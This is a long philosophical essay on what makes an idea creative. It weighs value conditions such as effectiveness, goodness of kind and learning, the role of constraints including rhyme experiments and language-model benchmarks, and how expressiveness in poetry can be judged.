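In 1999 the philosopher David Novitz proposed that a creative act must be intended to have "real value to some people" and must potentially have it. In 2003 he argued that deliberately harmful acts are destructive and therefore not creative, because creation and destruction exclude each other.

Livingston finds an equivocation in Novitz's later argument. Nobody can create and destroy the same thing in the same sense at the same time, but a torturer creates a device and hurts a person. The victim may survive, and then the torturer has destroyed nothing. Destruction can also be good when the thing destroyed is bad. The earlier version depends on what counts as real value to some people. If a torture device has real value to the torturer, the condition is too weak to exclude it. If it doesn't, the device is a counterexample for anyone who finds it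 creative, and Novitz gives no further reason to deny that it is creative.

One could try to support Novitz by treating creativity as a virtue and adding the ancient doctrine that nobody has one virtue without the others. A murderer could not then be creative, because he is neither kind nor just. Livingston replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Aristotle allowed that villains can be clever, and creativity may be like cleverness.

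### Effective for its end, or good of its kind

Livingston himself requires a creative act to be an effective means to its end, whether the end is good, bad or indifferent. He reaches this condition by comparing three high jumpers. Valeriy Brumel set the first of his six world records in 1961 with the familiar straddle technique. Richard Fosbury turned his back to the bar and won Olympic gold with his "flop" in 1968. Debbie Brill independently developed much the same jump about two years after he did. Brumel's performance was exceptional but not creative, while Fosbury and Brill each found a new way over the bar. By Livingston's definition, an act is creative if a person succeeds in doing something by a means she has not used for that purpose before and did not get from anyone else.

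The murderer meets this condition without anyone having to find good in what he does, but complete failures do not meet it. Livingston thinks it would be wrong to call an elaborate but hopeless chess opening creative, however much its inventor believed in it. But a novice who wants to lose, and works out that bringing the king out early will help, is mildly creative. The early aviators whose inventive machines crashed look like counterexamples, but Livingston replies that part of what they did was effective. A machine that generated enough lift to leave the ground was a real advance, even if it crashed for lack of steering, and the creative part was its solution to the problem of lift.

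This reply seems too permissive, because nearly every failure succeeds in some part. The torture device presumably grips and stretches its victims as designed, so it counts as creative if one judges the mechanism but not if one judges the torture, and Livingston gives no rule for dividing an act into parts. His condition also makes creativity depend on luck. Suppose two engineers independently design the same ingenious bridge, but a dishonest foundry sells one of them bad iron. Her bridge collapses and his stands, yet it would be strange to call only his design creative. Livingston could answer that both designs were effective, though only one bridge was. But a design would then count as effective if it would have worked with decent iron, which is a weaker condition than the successful performance he requires.

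Berys Gaut, another philosopher, requires a creative thing to be good of its kind. An ingenious murder can be good as a murder without being good, just as a good burglar need not be a good person. The failed torture device is a problem for this view because it is not good as a torture device. Gaut could reply that it is good of another kind, since it might make an excellent means of execution. But everything belongs to many kinds, and if we can choose freely among them, almost anything is good of some kind. Hills and Bird suggest that the relevant kind is usually the one the maker intended, which here is an instrument of torture.

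Brainard reads Gaut as holding that creativity is good without qualification when it makes something a better example of its kind and the kind itself is good, which covers medical devices but not torture devices. She has two objections. The first is that many kinds are neither good nor bad. Political speech, for instance, includes both appeals for justice and defences of injustice. If Gaut accepted every kind that isn't bad, creativity that made an unjust speech more persuasive would count as good. The second is that some objects belong to both a good kind and a bad one, such as the halo braces and electric shock devices that both doctors and torturers use.

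These are serious problems for Gaut's account of why creativity is worth having. But someone could give up that account and still hold that creative things must be good of their kind. Brainard grants that a thing can belong to several kinds, and that this doesn't make it hard to judge how good an example it is of each kind.

She also attributes to Gaut the claim that creativity makes a thing better of its kind. Grant, in *Creativity as an Artistic Merit*, gives a reason to doubt that this holds outside the arts. Creativity is part of what makes *Ulysses* a good work of art, but it doesn't make an explanation a better explanation.

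### Creativity as successful exploration

Brainard thinks that creativity always has epistemic value, the kind of value that knowledge and understanding have, because creativity is successful exploration. Artists and scientists, including Henri Matisse and the astronomer Edwin Hubble, have described their work as exploring. In her sense, to explore is to set out to discover something without a predetermined plan for getting there, so a tourist on a guided tour isn't exploring, and neither is a cook who follows a recipe exactly. Brainard derives six features of creativity from this definition: it is a kind of process, only agents can achieve it, it comes in degrees, its results are new to the person, it follows no formula, and it has epistemic value because a successful explorer discovers something.

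The murderer is therefore not a counterexample. Brainard imagines a detective who stops him by creatively anticipating his moves. Both men have come to understand how to stalk and kill people, so their creativity has the same epistemic value, although its moral value differs enormously. Tesla is a harder case. Brainard argues that he came to understand that if thoughts left images on the retina, one could photograph them by lighting the retina. That conditional can be true even though thoughts leave no such images.

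It is less clear that a failed inventor always learns something. Brainard supports this claim with Gaut's principle that a person who is creative in making something cannot know in advance exactly what she is aiming at and exactly how to achieve it. Brainard seems to infer that the person finds out along the way. But the principle only rules out knowing beforehand, and the person may not know afterwards either.

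Suppose an inventor designs a perpetual motion machine, a wheel with weights on hinged arms. He knows that a weight has more turning force the further it is from the axle, so he makes the arms swing outwards on one side and concludes that this side will keep pulling the wheel round. He overlooks that this leaves more of the weights on the other side, so the two sides balance. Unlike Tesla, who reasoned well from a false premise, this inventor reasons badly from true ones. He falsely believes both that the wheel will turn and that it would turn if his assumptions about weights were true. If he dies before building it, he will never find out that he was wrong. His design might still be highly ingenious.

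Brainard could say that the wheel's designer must have learned something smaller, perhaps about hinges, or at least what such a wheel would look like. He probably did, but if that is enough, then someone who types random letters has learned which letters came out, and the learning requirement excludes hardly anything that is new to its maker. Brainard gives an example of failed exploration, in which a comedian writes down a joke and then realises that she had heard it in another comedian's set. She fails because the joke isn't new to her, so the example doesn't show that the learning requirement excludes anything by itself. Creative people usually learn something substantial, which is a good reason to value creativity, but that doesn't mean they always do.

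### Description and praise in one word

Sánchez-Dorado objects to treating novelty and value as separate ingredients of creativity. She classes "creative" among what the philosopher Bernard Williams called thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling Maria "dogmatic", for example, describes her as holding strong beliefs and criticises her for it, whereas someone who approved would call her "assertive". For contrast, Sánchez-Dorado borrows the invented word "gred", which means good and red. A gred mitten is good at warming a hand and is also red, but the two facts are unrelated. A creative scientific model, however, is valuable because of the way it is new.

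She calls this limited merit "valuable-in-a-way", and says that its minimal form in science is making a tradition and its possibilities clearer. In 1949 the economist Phillips built a hydraulic model of an economy, with water running through tanks and pipes. Economists built very few others like it, but it made visible some assumptions they had long relied on. Sánchez-Dorado says something similar about Leonardo's flying machines, which Hills and Bird had cited as ideas that are recognisably creative whether or not they would work. The drawings helped show that people could not fly by fully imitating birds but might be able to glide.

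Even a creative crime has some merit on this view, because it may reveal patterns in earlier crimes or suggest more effective methods. Sánchez-Dorado argues that if "creative" were a neutral word, people would not feel uneasy when they "admit" that the 9/11 attacks were creative. She adds that "elegant" and "rigorous" are still considered compliments even though people also use them to describe crimes.

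The unease is weaker evidence than it seems, since people also "have to admit" that a rival's car is faster, and "faster" is purely descriptive. A bigger difficulty is that almost any new idea is valuable in some way. Sánchez-Dorado accepts that Herschel's ideas about the Moon were creative, and therefore valuable in a way, but doesn't say which tradition they clarified. If we infer an idea's value from its creativity, we can't also use that value to decide whether the idea is creative. She does find it difficult to imagine anyone calling a crime creative if it was totally ineffective or threw no light on earlier ones, and the torture device is close to that limit.

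### Value that an idea might have had

In 2016 Giovanni Corazza proposed that creativity requires only potential originality and effectiveness, so an idea can be creative before anyone has developed or recognised it. Abraham describes this as a less rigid definition that better captures how the creative process unfolds. Its weakness is that almost anything is potentially useful to somebody.

In *Creativity as potentially valuable improbable constructions*, Fedyk and Xu (2021) define a mental process as creative when it constructs ideas that are potentially valuable and that are improbable given what the person already believes. An idea may be valuable because it helps someone learn or because it expresses expertise unusually well. Fedyk and Xu don't think usefulness is what makes ideas creative, partly because people considered Riemannian geometry and the drug sildenafil creative when neither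 seemed particularly useful. Young children are also clearly creative, although they often can't know what their ideas might be good for.

An idea with no value can still be potentially valuable in Fedyk and Xu's sense if it came from mental processes like those that typically produce valuable ideas. Van Gogh's paintings vary in quality, but the same processes produced them. Value can therefore be part of the definition of creativity even if Hills and Bird are right that the same disposition produced Tesla's and Herschel's good and bad ideas.

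But the idea's own merits then hardly matter. If Tesla and a crank drew the same thought camera, it could be creative when Tesla drew it and uncreative when the crank did, because the crank's way of thinking never produces anything of value. We also have to decide which ways of thinking count as alike. Tesla's thinking about the camera was imaginative, like his work on alternating current, but he probably checked his premises much less carefully.

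James Grant looks instead at what the creator had reason to expect. In an earlier paper that Livingston discusses, Grant requires that the creator could plausibly believe the idea had a reasonable chance of contributing something significant, and that the idea be neither derivative nor obvious. Saccheri qualifies, and so does the torturer if his design looked likely to work. Tesla is a doubtful case, because even in 1933 there was little reason to suppose that thoughts appear on the retina. Livingston objects that a hopeless chess opening isn't creative just because its inventor believes in it. Grant can agree if the belief is unreasonable, but a careful beginner may have reason to find an opening promising even if no master would try it. It is unclear whose beliefs would matter for a language model's idea, but one can ask what an informed reader would have had reason to expect from it.

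### Choosing by purpose

The table shows what each condition implies about the five cases, assuming each idea was new to its author. Some verdicts are inferences, since few of these writers discuss every case.

| Required besides novelty | Inventive murder | Failed torture device | Thought camera | Saccheri's proof | Siren symphony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Creative | Creative | Creative | Creative | Creative |
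| Intention to make something new | Creative | Creative | Creative | Creative | Creative |
| Potential benefit and no deliberate harm | Not creative | Not creative | Unclear | Creative | Creative |
| Effectiveness for its end | Creative | Only in part | Not creative | Only in part | Depends on the aim |
| Being good of its kind | Creative | Not creative | Not creative | Not as a proof | Unclear |
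| The author learns something | Creative | Probably creative | Creative | Creative | Probably creative |
| Merit inseparable from its novelty | Creative | Doubtful | Unclear | Creative | Probably creative |
| Thinking of a kind that typically yields value | Probably creative | Probably creative | Creative | Creative | Creative |
| A reasonable prospect of success | Creative | Creative | Doubtful | Creative | Creative |

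The positions differ most on the failed torture device, and intuitions about it are unlikely to settle which position is right. It makes more sense to ask what the definition is for. A psychologist who studies imagination can leave value out, because a person's worthless ideas may reveal as much about her imagination as her good ones. A teacher may care most about whether the pupil learned something. Historians and critics usually mean to praise what they call creative, so they can use the word both to describe and to praise, as long as they say what the merit was.

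Effectiveness is the best kind of value to require of finished, tested solutions, such as a bridge or a piece of software. The judge should state the goal before seeing the results, because afterwards it is always possible to find some part that worked. For an untested research proposal, the judge should ask whether an informed reader would give it a reasonable chance of success. If the experiment later fails, that does not make the proposal less creative, and the failure should be recorded separately.

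Evaluators also need to record harm separately from creativity. Someone testing whether a language model can devise new kinds of attack must be able to call a plan both creative and dangerous. Under Novitz's definition, a harmful plan would not count as creative, however inventive it was.

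## Stating the constraints that a creative idea has to meet

People use the word "constraint" both for what a creative work has to achieve and for what its maker is allowed to do, and it covers at least four different things. *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016) recounts an example that involves all four. Theodor Geisel, known as Dr. Seuss, wrote *Green Eggs and Ham* after his publisher challenged him to write a compelling children's story with no more than 50 different words. His goal was a story that children would enjoy. He also had to follow the rules of the domain, such as English grammar and the conventions of rhyming verse. The 50-word limit was a rule he chose to adopt, since he could have declined the challenge. Like any author, he also had limited time.

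Breaking these constraints would have had different consequences. If the story had bored children, it would have failed. An ungrammatical line might have been a mistake or a good joke. A fifty-first word would have lost him the challenge but left the story about as good, and finishing a month late would not have made it worse. The role of a condition can also depend on the project. A deadline usually limits the work, but for someone designing a vaccine during an epidemic it is part of the goal.

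### Boden's conceptual spaces

Boden's account of creativity is mainly about the rules of a domain, which are part of its conceptual space. Some spaces are much larger than others. Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, note that noughts and crosses has only 765 distinct positions and that following eight ordered rules guarantees at least a draw, which leaves little room for creativity. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The program Chinook can play it perfectly, but human players can't follow its solution, so they may still need creativity even though a computer doesn't.

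The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of Boden's three types of creativity. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a mermaid or Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity means finding something that existing rules already permit. Dickens described Scrooge with seven adjectives in a row, which is unusual but allowed, because English grammar sets no limit on their number. Transformational creativity means changing the rules. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key, Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's parallel postulate, and Kekulé dropped the assumption that molecules form open chains when he worked out that benzene is a ring.

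Boden considers transformation the deepest type of creativity. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she describes it as thinking something that the conceptual spaces in one's mind did not previously allow. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she argues that AI can model all three types, including transformation.

Whether an idea explores a space or transforms it depends on how one describes the space. A composer who thought only in keys could not have written atonal music. But every note Schoenberg used was already on the piano, so one could also say that he explored the space of all sequences of notes. Boden can reply that the relevant space is the one in the creator's own mind. This is reasonable for Schoenberg, whose training is well known, but hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has written down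 the rules by which it composes.

If some of the most creative ideas break the rules of their domain, then obeying those rules can't be necessary for creativity. It is less clear whether an idea can break every constraint and still be creative.

### The burning buggy

In his 2008 essay "Lawful Creativity", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that breaking a rule isn't enough to make an idea creative. He is responding to the popular view that creativity means jumping out of the system, which would make any law of creativity just another rule for creative people to break. As a counterexample, he imagines someone who unhitches the horses from a buggy, loads it with fuel and sets the fuel alight. If the buggy then travels quickly and safely, the person has invented a vehicle with an internal combustion engine. If it explodes, experienced engineers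 will cite it as a reason to use horses. Both versions break the rule against lighting fires in vehicles, but only the first is creative, because it still transports people.

Yudkowsky argues that a creative surprise is an idea that ranks high in one's preference ordering and low in one's search ordering. The preference ordering ranks options by how well they meet the goal, and the search ordering is the sequence in which one would consider them. He uses an imagined quantum experiment to argue that surprise alone isn't enough. An event with a probability of one in a million occurs, which is very surprising, but nobody would call it creative.

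He illustrates this with an engineer who lived before engines and devised a code for describing effective vehicles, with short symbols for common features such as horses. If the engineer is 99.99% sure that a good vehicle is not on fire, describing one that is on fire takes a 14-bit prefix, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 carries about 13.3 bits of information. The description of a car is therefore long, and the engineer learns a great deal from it, including that a rule he relied on was false.

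On this account, creativity is relative to the person searching, as Boden's psychological novelty is. Someone whose search ordering matched her preference ordering would always think of the best option first and never be surprised by it, though other people might find her ideas astonishing.

### Twenty bits of selection

A result can be improbable without meeting a target set in advance. Suppose that one design in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, meets such a target. Each bit of selection halves the field, so finding a design that works takes 20 bits, and someone trying designs at random would need about a million attempts on average. Now suppose that someone tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the result as ones and zeros. That exact string also had a probability of one in 2²⁰, but producing it took one attempt and no selection. Every other string would have been equally improbable, and calling this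 one the target afterwards doesn't mean that any selection took place.

Loosely stated targets have a similar effect. If a judge accepts any of 1,000 targets, each met by a different design, about one design in 1,049 will succeed, so success takes about 10 bits of selection instead of 20. If the judge can think of a target for every design, success takes no selection.

Ventura and Brown calculate how rare success is in some real and imaginary spaces. Of the 17,576 possible strings of three letters, 1,340 (7.6%) are in the Scrabble dictionary. Finding a valid word therefore takes less than 4 bits of selection, and a program that works through the alphabet from "aaa" reaches "aah" on its eighth try. Success is far rarer in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary collection of every possible book of 410 pages. By their rough estimate, one book in 10⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰ consists entirely of English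 words. Finding one would take about 2.2 million bits of selection, and its words could still be in a meaningless order.

A success can be rare enough to measure many bits without being creative. Opening a safe with a million combinations takes about 20 bits, but trying them all in order isn't creative. If the right combination is the last one the thief tries, it is high in his preference ordering and low in his search ordering, so Yudkowsky's formula seems to count it as a creative surprise. Yudkowsky could answer that the thief had no reason to expect any combination more than another, whereas the engineer had a good reason to expect vehicles not to be on fire. But then the formula also needs to require that the search ordering reflects beliefs about what is likely to work.

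### Whether some criterion always remains

Yudkowsky argues that creativity needs a target even in famous cases of rule-breaking, because people who break one rule are still serving a higher criterion. An inventor who replaces horses with fire still wants to travel, and one who replaces travel with a virtual office still wants to work with other people. Someone who decided to starve instead of finding a new way to get food would not impress anybody.

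Non-Euclidean geometry fits this reply well. Lobachevsky abandoned the parallel postulate, but his theorems still had to be consistent. Mathematicians had insisted on consistency long before him, and Saccheri's attempts to prove the postulate had depended on it.

Schoenberg's case is less clear. In the early 1920s he adopted a method based on a fixed order of all twelve notes, which gave his pieces a new rule to follow, but he had already been writing atonal music for more than a decade. Those earlier pieces arguably still had to be coherent, but a listener in 1910 who thought coherence required a key would have said they failed, and one who disagreed would have had trouble explaining what coherence now required.

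Yudkowsky's treatment of modern art is the weakest part of his argument. He says that even a heap of rubbish in a gallery has to satisfy an unspoken rule that critics must be able to praise its boldness with a straight face. He thinks a realistic landscape would break this rule because untrained viewers would enjoy it. To show that there are limits, he imagines a performance that the artist never gave and never mentions to anyone, which could not pass as art. The rule is a guess about what critics want, though it may be a fair joke about some galleries. John Cage's *4′33″*, in which the musicians play nothing, might instead be meant to make an audience notice the sounds in the hall. The piece fits both criteria, and it would be easy to invent more.

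The same is true of any object, just as almost anything is a good example of some kind of thing. If "a higher criterion remains" means only that nothing can be good without a standard, the claim is true but excludes nothing. It becomes informative when the standard was set before the result and would have ruled out most of the alternatives. Consistency in geometry meets both conditions. Critical praise meets the second, since critics ignore most of what artists make, but nobody can use it to judge a work before critics have responded.

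Sometimes the standard applies to a procedure rather than its result. In *The illusion of freedom*, Ross, Glăveanu and Chemero describe how Marcel Duchamp dropped three threads, each a metre long, and cut rulers to match the curves they fell in. Any other curves would have served him equally well, so he did not select their shapes. If the work is creative, it is because of the rule he chose, and judging it requires comparing that rule with others he might have followed.

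Artists often start without knowing what they are trying to make, so requiring a standard beforehand may seem too strict. Langkau (2026), in *The Role of Value in Creative Imagining*, discusses a poem by Louise Glück that began with a plain sentence from a dream about a man who has white bowls. Glück felt at once that the sentence was "a gold mine", although she didn't yet know what the poem would be about. Langkau concludes that the value Glück saw in the line itself guided her, rather than a prior aim. But her taste had presumably formed over decades of writing, so she could already have had a standard even though she couldn't have stated it. When a standard is a matter of taste, judges can't write it down in advance, but they can at least choose the readers and the works for comparison before seeing the result.

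Langkau also separates constraints, which determine what one may imagine, from guidance, which explains how the imagining proceeds. When someone imagines fitting a suitcase into an overhead locker, their sizes are constraints, but these don't determine which way to turn the suitcase next. Constraints also don't have to apply at every step. Einstein imagined travelling alongside a beam of light, which is physically impossible, and the laws of physics applied again only when he worked out what followed. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a line of thought because one of its steps breaks a constraint that only the conclusion has to meet.

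### The case against appropriateness

Dorin and Korb deny that creative work has to be appropriate, just as they deny that it has to be valuable. In 1966 the artist Bernar Venet made a graph of the function y = −x²/4 as a work of art, and it now belongs to the Centre Pompidou. A defender of appropriateness could say that such works meet the constraints of art in new ways, but Dorin and Korb think that artists can also violate those constraints. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie had argued that a person is a creative visual artist only if the work meets the constraints that distinguish visual art from everything else. Dorin and Korb reply that breaking those constraints casts doubt on whether the work is visual art, not on whether it is creative. They add that Boden cannot consistently require appropriateness, because she describes dropping a tradition as a common route to new ideas.

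This is convincing as an argument about genres. If Venet's graph turned out to be mathematics and not art, his idea would be no less creative. But the definition Dorin and Korb reject also uses "appropriate" to mean useful and suited to the task, and their argument doesn't cover those meanings. If a workshop reliably set fire to buggies, which carriage makers had hardly ever done, its method would be creative by Dorin and Korb's definition because it makes a previously improbable result likely. Yet the method would only destroy buggies, without breaking any genre's rules in an interesting way. A creative idea may ignore the rules of its domain, but it is much harder to see how it could do without any goal.

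### Defining creativity and increasing it

The claim that creative ideas must meet some constraint is about what the word "creative" means. People often confuse it with the claim that adding constraints increases creativity, which is about cause and effect. In *Integrated Constraints in Creativity* (2023), Tromp (who published the Dr. Seuss article as Haught-Tromp) makes both claims, proposing a definition of creativity based on constraints and predicting how different types of constraint will affect it.

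Experiments on whether constraints increase or decrease creativity compare more constrained work with less constrained work. Ross and colleagues think that whether constraints help or hurt is the wrong question. All creative work happens in a world of materials, other people and cultural norms, so there is no unconstrained creativity to compare it with. They would rather study how people work with constraints, as a woodturner does with the grain of a particular piece of wood. They are right that nobody works without constraints, but the original question is still meaningful because the experiments don't need an unconstrained case.

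The claim about cause and effect is more surprising than the claim about meaning, because adding a condition never increases the number of acceptable results and usually reduces it. A person searching blindly would therefore usually succeed less often with each new condition. If constraints help, they must do so by changing where people look.

### The rhyme experiments

Haught-Tromp tested this with greeting cards. In the first experiment, 64 students at Rider University wrote two-line rhymes for eight messages, such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". In one block of trials, each rhyme had to include a given noun, such as "frog", "vest" or "harp"; the other block had no required nouns. Half of the students began with each block. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated the creativity of every rhyme from 1 to 10. Haught-Tromp excluded five participants, mostly for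 not following the instructions or leaving too many trials unfinished. For the remaining participants, the average rating was 5.18 with a required noun and 4.29 without one.

In the second experiment, 48 other students did a similar task, but wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind and then had to use them. The 46 students in the analysis averaged 5.13 with the nouns and 4.36 without. In both experiments the difference was more than three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for such a brief instruction.

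In one sample of what the judges saw, a student who had to use "dog" wrote of loving someone "as much as a dog loves his bone / And a teen loves his phone". In another, a student with no required noun wrote "I will write you a letter / To help you feel better".

A required noun restricts the writer but also supplies material. Anyone who has to put a frog into a birthday greeting will write something unusual, and in the first experiment Haught-Tromp chose the frog. The second experiment partly addresses this problem because the students chose their own nouns, but they chose them without regard to the message. Banning common words such as "cake" would be a better test of restriction alone.

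The best evidence that constraints changed how the students searched is that they wrote better rhymes without required nouns after the constrained block than before it. These rhymes averaged 4.80 after and 3.83 before in the first experiment, and 4.60 and 4.14 in the second. General practice probably doesn't explain the difference in the first experiment, because rhymes with required nouns were no better in the second block (5.14) than in the first (5.23). Haught-Tromp suggests that students who had worked with a constraint went on looking for constraints of their own. Without constraints, people tend to settle for the strongest associations, which are usually clichés.

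The judges gave a single score for creativity, so the results don't show whether the rhymes became more original, more fitting or both. Haught-Tromp also acknowledges that the experiments tested one kind of constraint on one kind of task, and that enough constraints would leave only one possible answer. An earlier paper, *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production* (Haught, 2015), found that people wrote more creative sentences about things shown in line drawings than about the same things named by nouns. Haught counts a drawing as the tighter constraint, but a drawing also gives the writer more details to use, which is the same difficulty as with the frog.

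The conditions people work under seem to affect their creativity differently from constraints on the content of the task. Haught-Tromp cites experiments by Teresa Amabile and colleagues in which people were less creative when someone watched them, when they expected to be evaluated, or when they worked for a reward agreed in advance.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

*Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* (Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, 2019) reviews 145 studies of organisations and sorts the constraints into three groups. Input constraints are shortages of time, money, people or materials. Process constraints are rules about how to do the work, and output constraints are specifications for the result.

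The findings conflict within every group:

- **Inputs.** Firms with spare resources often spent more on research and filed more patents, but other studies found that spare resources made firms less willing to explore. In one experiment, merely thinking about scarcity made people more creative, because they relied less on familiar solutions.
- **Processes.** Employees were more creative when they had more freedom to decide how to do their jobs. Formal procedures nevertheless helped teams develop new products, unless the controls were too strict.
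- **Outputs.** Researchers used to expect regulations to use up money that firms would otherwise spend on innovation. More recent studies found that emissions rules in Europe and the United States led to more patents.

Acar and colleagues explain the conflicting findings with an inverted U, in which creativity rises with the first constraints and falls once there are too many. Studies that found opposite effects may have looked at different parts of the curve. Some studies found the full curve, including several on time pressure, but for output constraints the evidence for it comes from two qualitative case studies. An inverted U is also easy to fit to mixed results, because it allows for a positive effect, a negative one or none. Acar and colleagues add that other factors can move the peak in either direction. Unless researchers predict where the peak will be, the curve is open to the same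 objection as a criterion invented afterwards.

The review also defines a constraint too narrowly, as any externally imposed factor that limits creativity or innovation. Read literally, this excludes constraints that help, which is clearly unintended, and rules that people impose on themselves. The review therefore says little about cases like Duchamp's threads. Many of the studies it covers also measured patents or research spending, which are at best indirect signs of creativity.

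In *(Re)thinking outside the box*, a meta-analysis of 111 published and unpublished studies, Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues (2022) found a significant positive relationship between constraints and creativity. This is better evidence that constraints help on average than a narrative review would provide, but the average covers such different constraints that it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular one. Kelsey Medeiros, who worked on the analysis, has also argued that researchers focus too much on an overall effect, and proposes studying how people perceive a constraint, which varies with the person and the situation.

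The timing of constraints may also matter. In *The Balancing Act*, participants designed a marketing campaign for a university football team and received constraints at different points in the process. Constraints seemed to help when they came early in idea generation, but too many seemed to make the campaigns less creative.

### Constraints in tests of language models

A similar pattern appears in some tests of language models. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) had models propose molecules with specified properties. A prompt could require a molecule to score highly for resembling known drugs (drug-likeness), be easy to make, be able to enter the brain from the blood, or be easily absorbed by the intestine. The models succeeded more often when they had to meet several of these requirements together than when they had to meet only the drug-likeness requirement.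 In almost every comparison, they also produced drug-like molecules more often when the prompt asked for one of the other properties than when it asked for drug-likeness.

Every molecule that meets all the requirements also meets the one for drug-likeness, so the added requirements made the target smaller, yet the models hit it more often, which a blind search could not do. This is probably because the properties tend to occur together and the models have learned some of them better than others, so a request for one leads the models to a region where the others are also common. The result shows how a constraint can improve a search, but it covers how often the molecules met the requirements, not how novel they were.

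Constraints unrelated to the goal may hinder a model without improving its ideas. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared ten ways of asking models for uses of an object. The prompt that banned titles and colons produced the least varied and least unusual ideas. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, since software can score answers in the same format as more alike than their ideas are.

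Benchmarks also differ in how they treat an idea that meets only some of its constraints. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) uses two that add constraints step by step. In NeoCoder, a solution to a programming problem counts only if it is correct and satisfies every constraint. In CS4, a story is written to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints, and its score is the proportion that a language model judges it to have met. A story that meets 30 of 39 constraints scores 77% on CS4, but would score nothing under NeoCoder's rule. Partial credit is reasonable when the constraints are matters of style and none is essential. It would be a bad way to judge the burning buggy, which might meet every requirement for weight, cost and comfort but be unable to move.

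## Judging expressiveness where usefulness does not apply

A poem can meet every constraint of its form and still be hardly worth reading, and usefulness is a poor name for what it lacks. Poems do have uses, such as at funerals and in exams. But someone who valued an elegy only because it calmed the mourners should be willing to replace it with a sedative that calmed them better, and few readers of poetry would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Music*, most philosophers tie an artwork's value to the experience it gives, and think it a mistake to value the work merely as a means to something else.

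In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood rejected the view that a work such as an elegy must be effective at making its audience sad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collingwood's Aesthetics* explains, he thought that a craft has an end its maker can describe beforehand, as when a carpenter draws a table and then builds it. On his view, setting out to produce a known emotion in an audience is also a craft, and the artist is not "a purveyor of drugs". He accepted that many artworks also involve craft, since nobody could put on an opera without planning. But he argued that some involve none, such as a poem that simply comes to the poet, so craft can't be what makes them art. This shows that a poem needn't achieve an end set beforehand, but effectiveness can still matter, since a horror story that frightens nobody has failed.

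It is better to require a poem to be good of its kind than to be useful, because an elegy can be good without being useful. But the judge still needs standards for elegies. These are less obvious than the standards for an umbrella, because a poem may be good for its rhythm, wit, imagery or form, or for its expressiveness, which is its power to convey or clarify a feeling, attitude or way of seeing.

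Expressiveness is an obvious standard for an elegy but not for all art. The philosopher Malcolm Budd points out that much valuable music isn't expressive, and that two equally expressive pieces can differ greatly in value because of their form. A judge therefore has to explain why expressiveness is the right standard for a given work. Whichever standard applies, meeting it may matter more than being new. Gaut (2003), in *Creativity and imagination*, says that people consider Picasso and Braque creative mainly because their Cubist paintings have artistic merit beyond their originality.

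### Two accounts of expression

For Collingwood, people express a feeling by finding out what it is. Someone starts with an agitation she can't identify. By putting it into words, paint or sound, she becomes conscious of it, and this eases her mind. She can't plan the result, because she doesn't know what she is expressing until she has made it. A poem also expresses one particular feeling, whereas the word "grief" covers many. Collingwood distinguishes expressing an emotion from betraying it. A person who blushes shows what she feels without clarifying it, and she may not notice that she is blushing.

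Philosophers still disagree about how much of Collingwood's account of expression is right. Dilworth's *Artistic Expression as Interpretation* (2004) argues that Collingwood's concept of expression is ambiguous in several ways and can't account for genuinely creative work. Dilworth proposes instead that artists interpret their initial emotions. Hopkins's *Imaginative Understanding, Affective Profiles, and the Expression of Emotion in Art* defends a position close to Collingwood's. On this view, a feeling has a profile, much as a visible object has a look, and grasping that profile is a different way of understanding the feeling from being able to name it. Neither account helps a judge much, because the judge has only the poem, and whether the poet clarified a feeling is a fact about the poet's mind.

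The other account puts expressiveness in the work. Stephen Davies, who wrote the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artistic expression* (2021), suggests that artworks present appearances of emotion, as masks and willow trees do. Artists sometimes express their own emotions by making expressive works, but a work can express an emotion whether or not its maker felt it. *Davies, Ch 6*, a set of lecture notes on Davies's views, adds that a composer's moods may come and go over the months she spends on a piece. Her sad music is like a sad face she has carved, which stays sad even if she is happy. Davies also holds that people respond to a sad work with sadness because they find sadness in it, and he denies that its expressiveness consists in its power to make them sad.

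If a language model feels nothing, then on Collingwood's account it can't express anything, however much its poems move people, because it has no feeling to clarify. A person who kept revising a prompt until the poem matched a feeling she couldn't name might still express that feeling through the model. On Davies's account, the model's poem can be as sad as any other, and it wouldn't be more expressive just because the model felt something.

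In *What is creative imagining?*, Langkau (2024) holds that felt value guides artistic imagining, and quotes the philosopher Katalin Balog's view that a painter who had never felt the "push and pull" of colours could produce art only by chance. Language models seem to be a counterexample, at least for writing. Even if they feel nothing, they don't produce words by chance, because they have learned from a vast amount of text by people who chose their words by feel.

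Davies's account is the more practical of the two for judging a finished text, because readers can check what a poem presents and argue about it. However, it sets too low a standard if any appearance of emotion counts. A cartoon face with a downturned mouth presents sadness, but nobody would call drawing another one creative. Collingwood's point about particularity is still useful here, because a judge who knows nothing about the author can ask whether a poem conveys one definite feeling or only a general one.

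### The missing letter in *La Disparition*

Perec's novel without the letter e shows how much a formal rule can convey. The rule is very severe in French. It excludes the articles *le*, *les*, *une* and *des*, the words for "and" and "is" (*et* and *est*), the pronoun *elle*, and most feminine adjectives, which usually end in e. *Je* and *de* can appear only before a vowel sound, where they shorten to *j'* and *d'*. The most common class of verbs loses its infinitive (*parler*) and, because the rule also excludes accented e's, its past participle (*parlé*). Perec could write that one man spoke (*parla*) or was speaking (*parlait*), but the plurals *parlèrent* and *parlaient* both contain an e.

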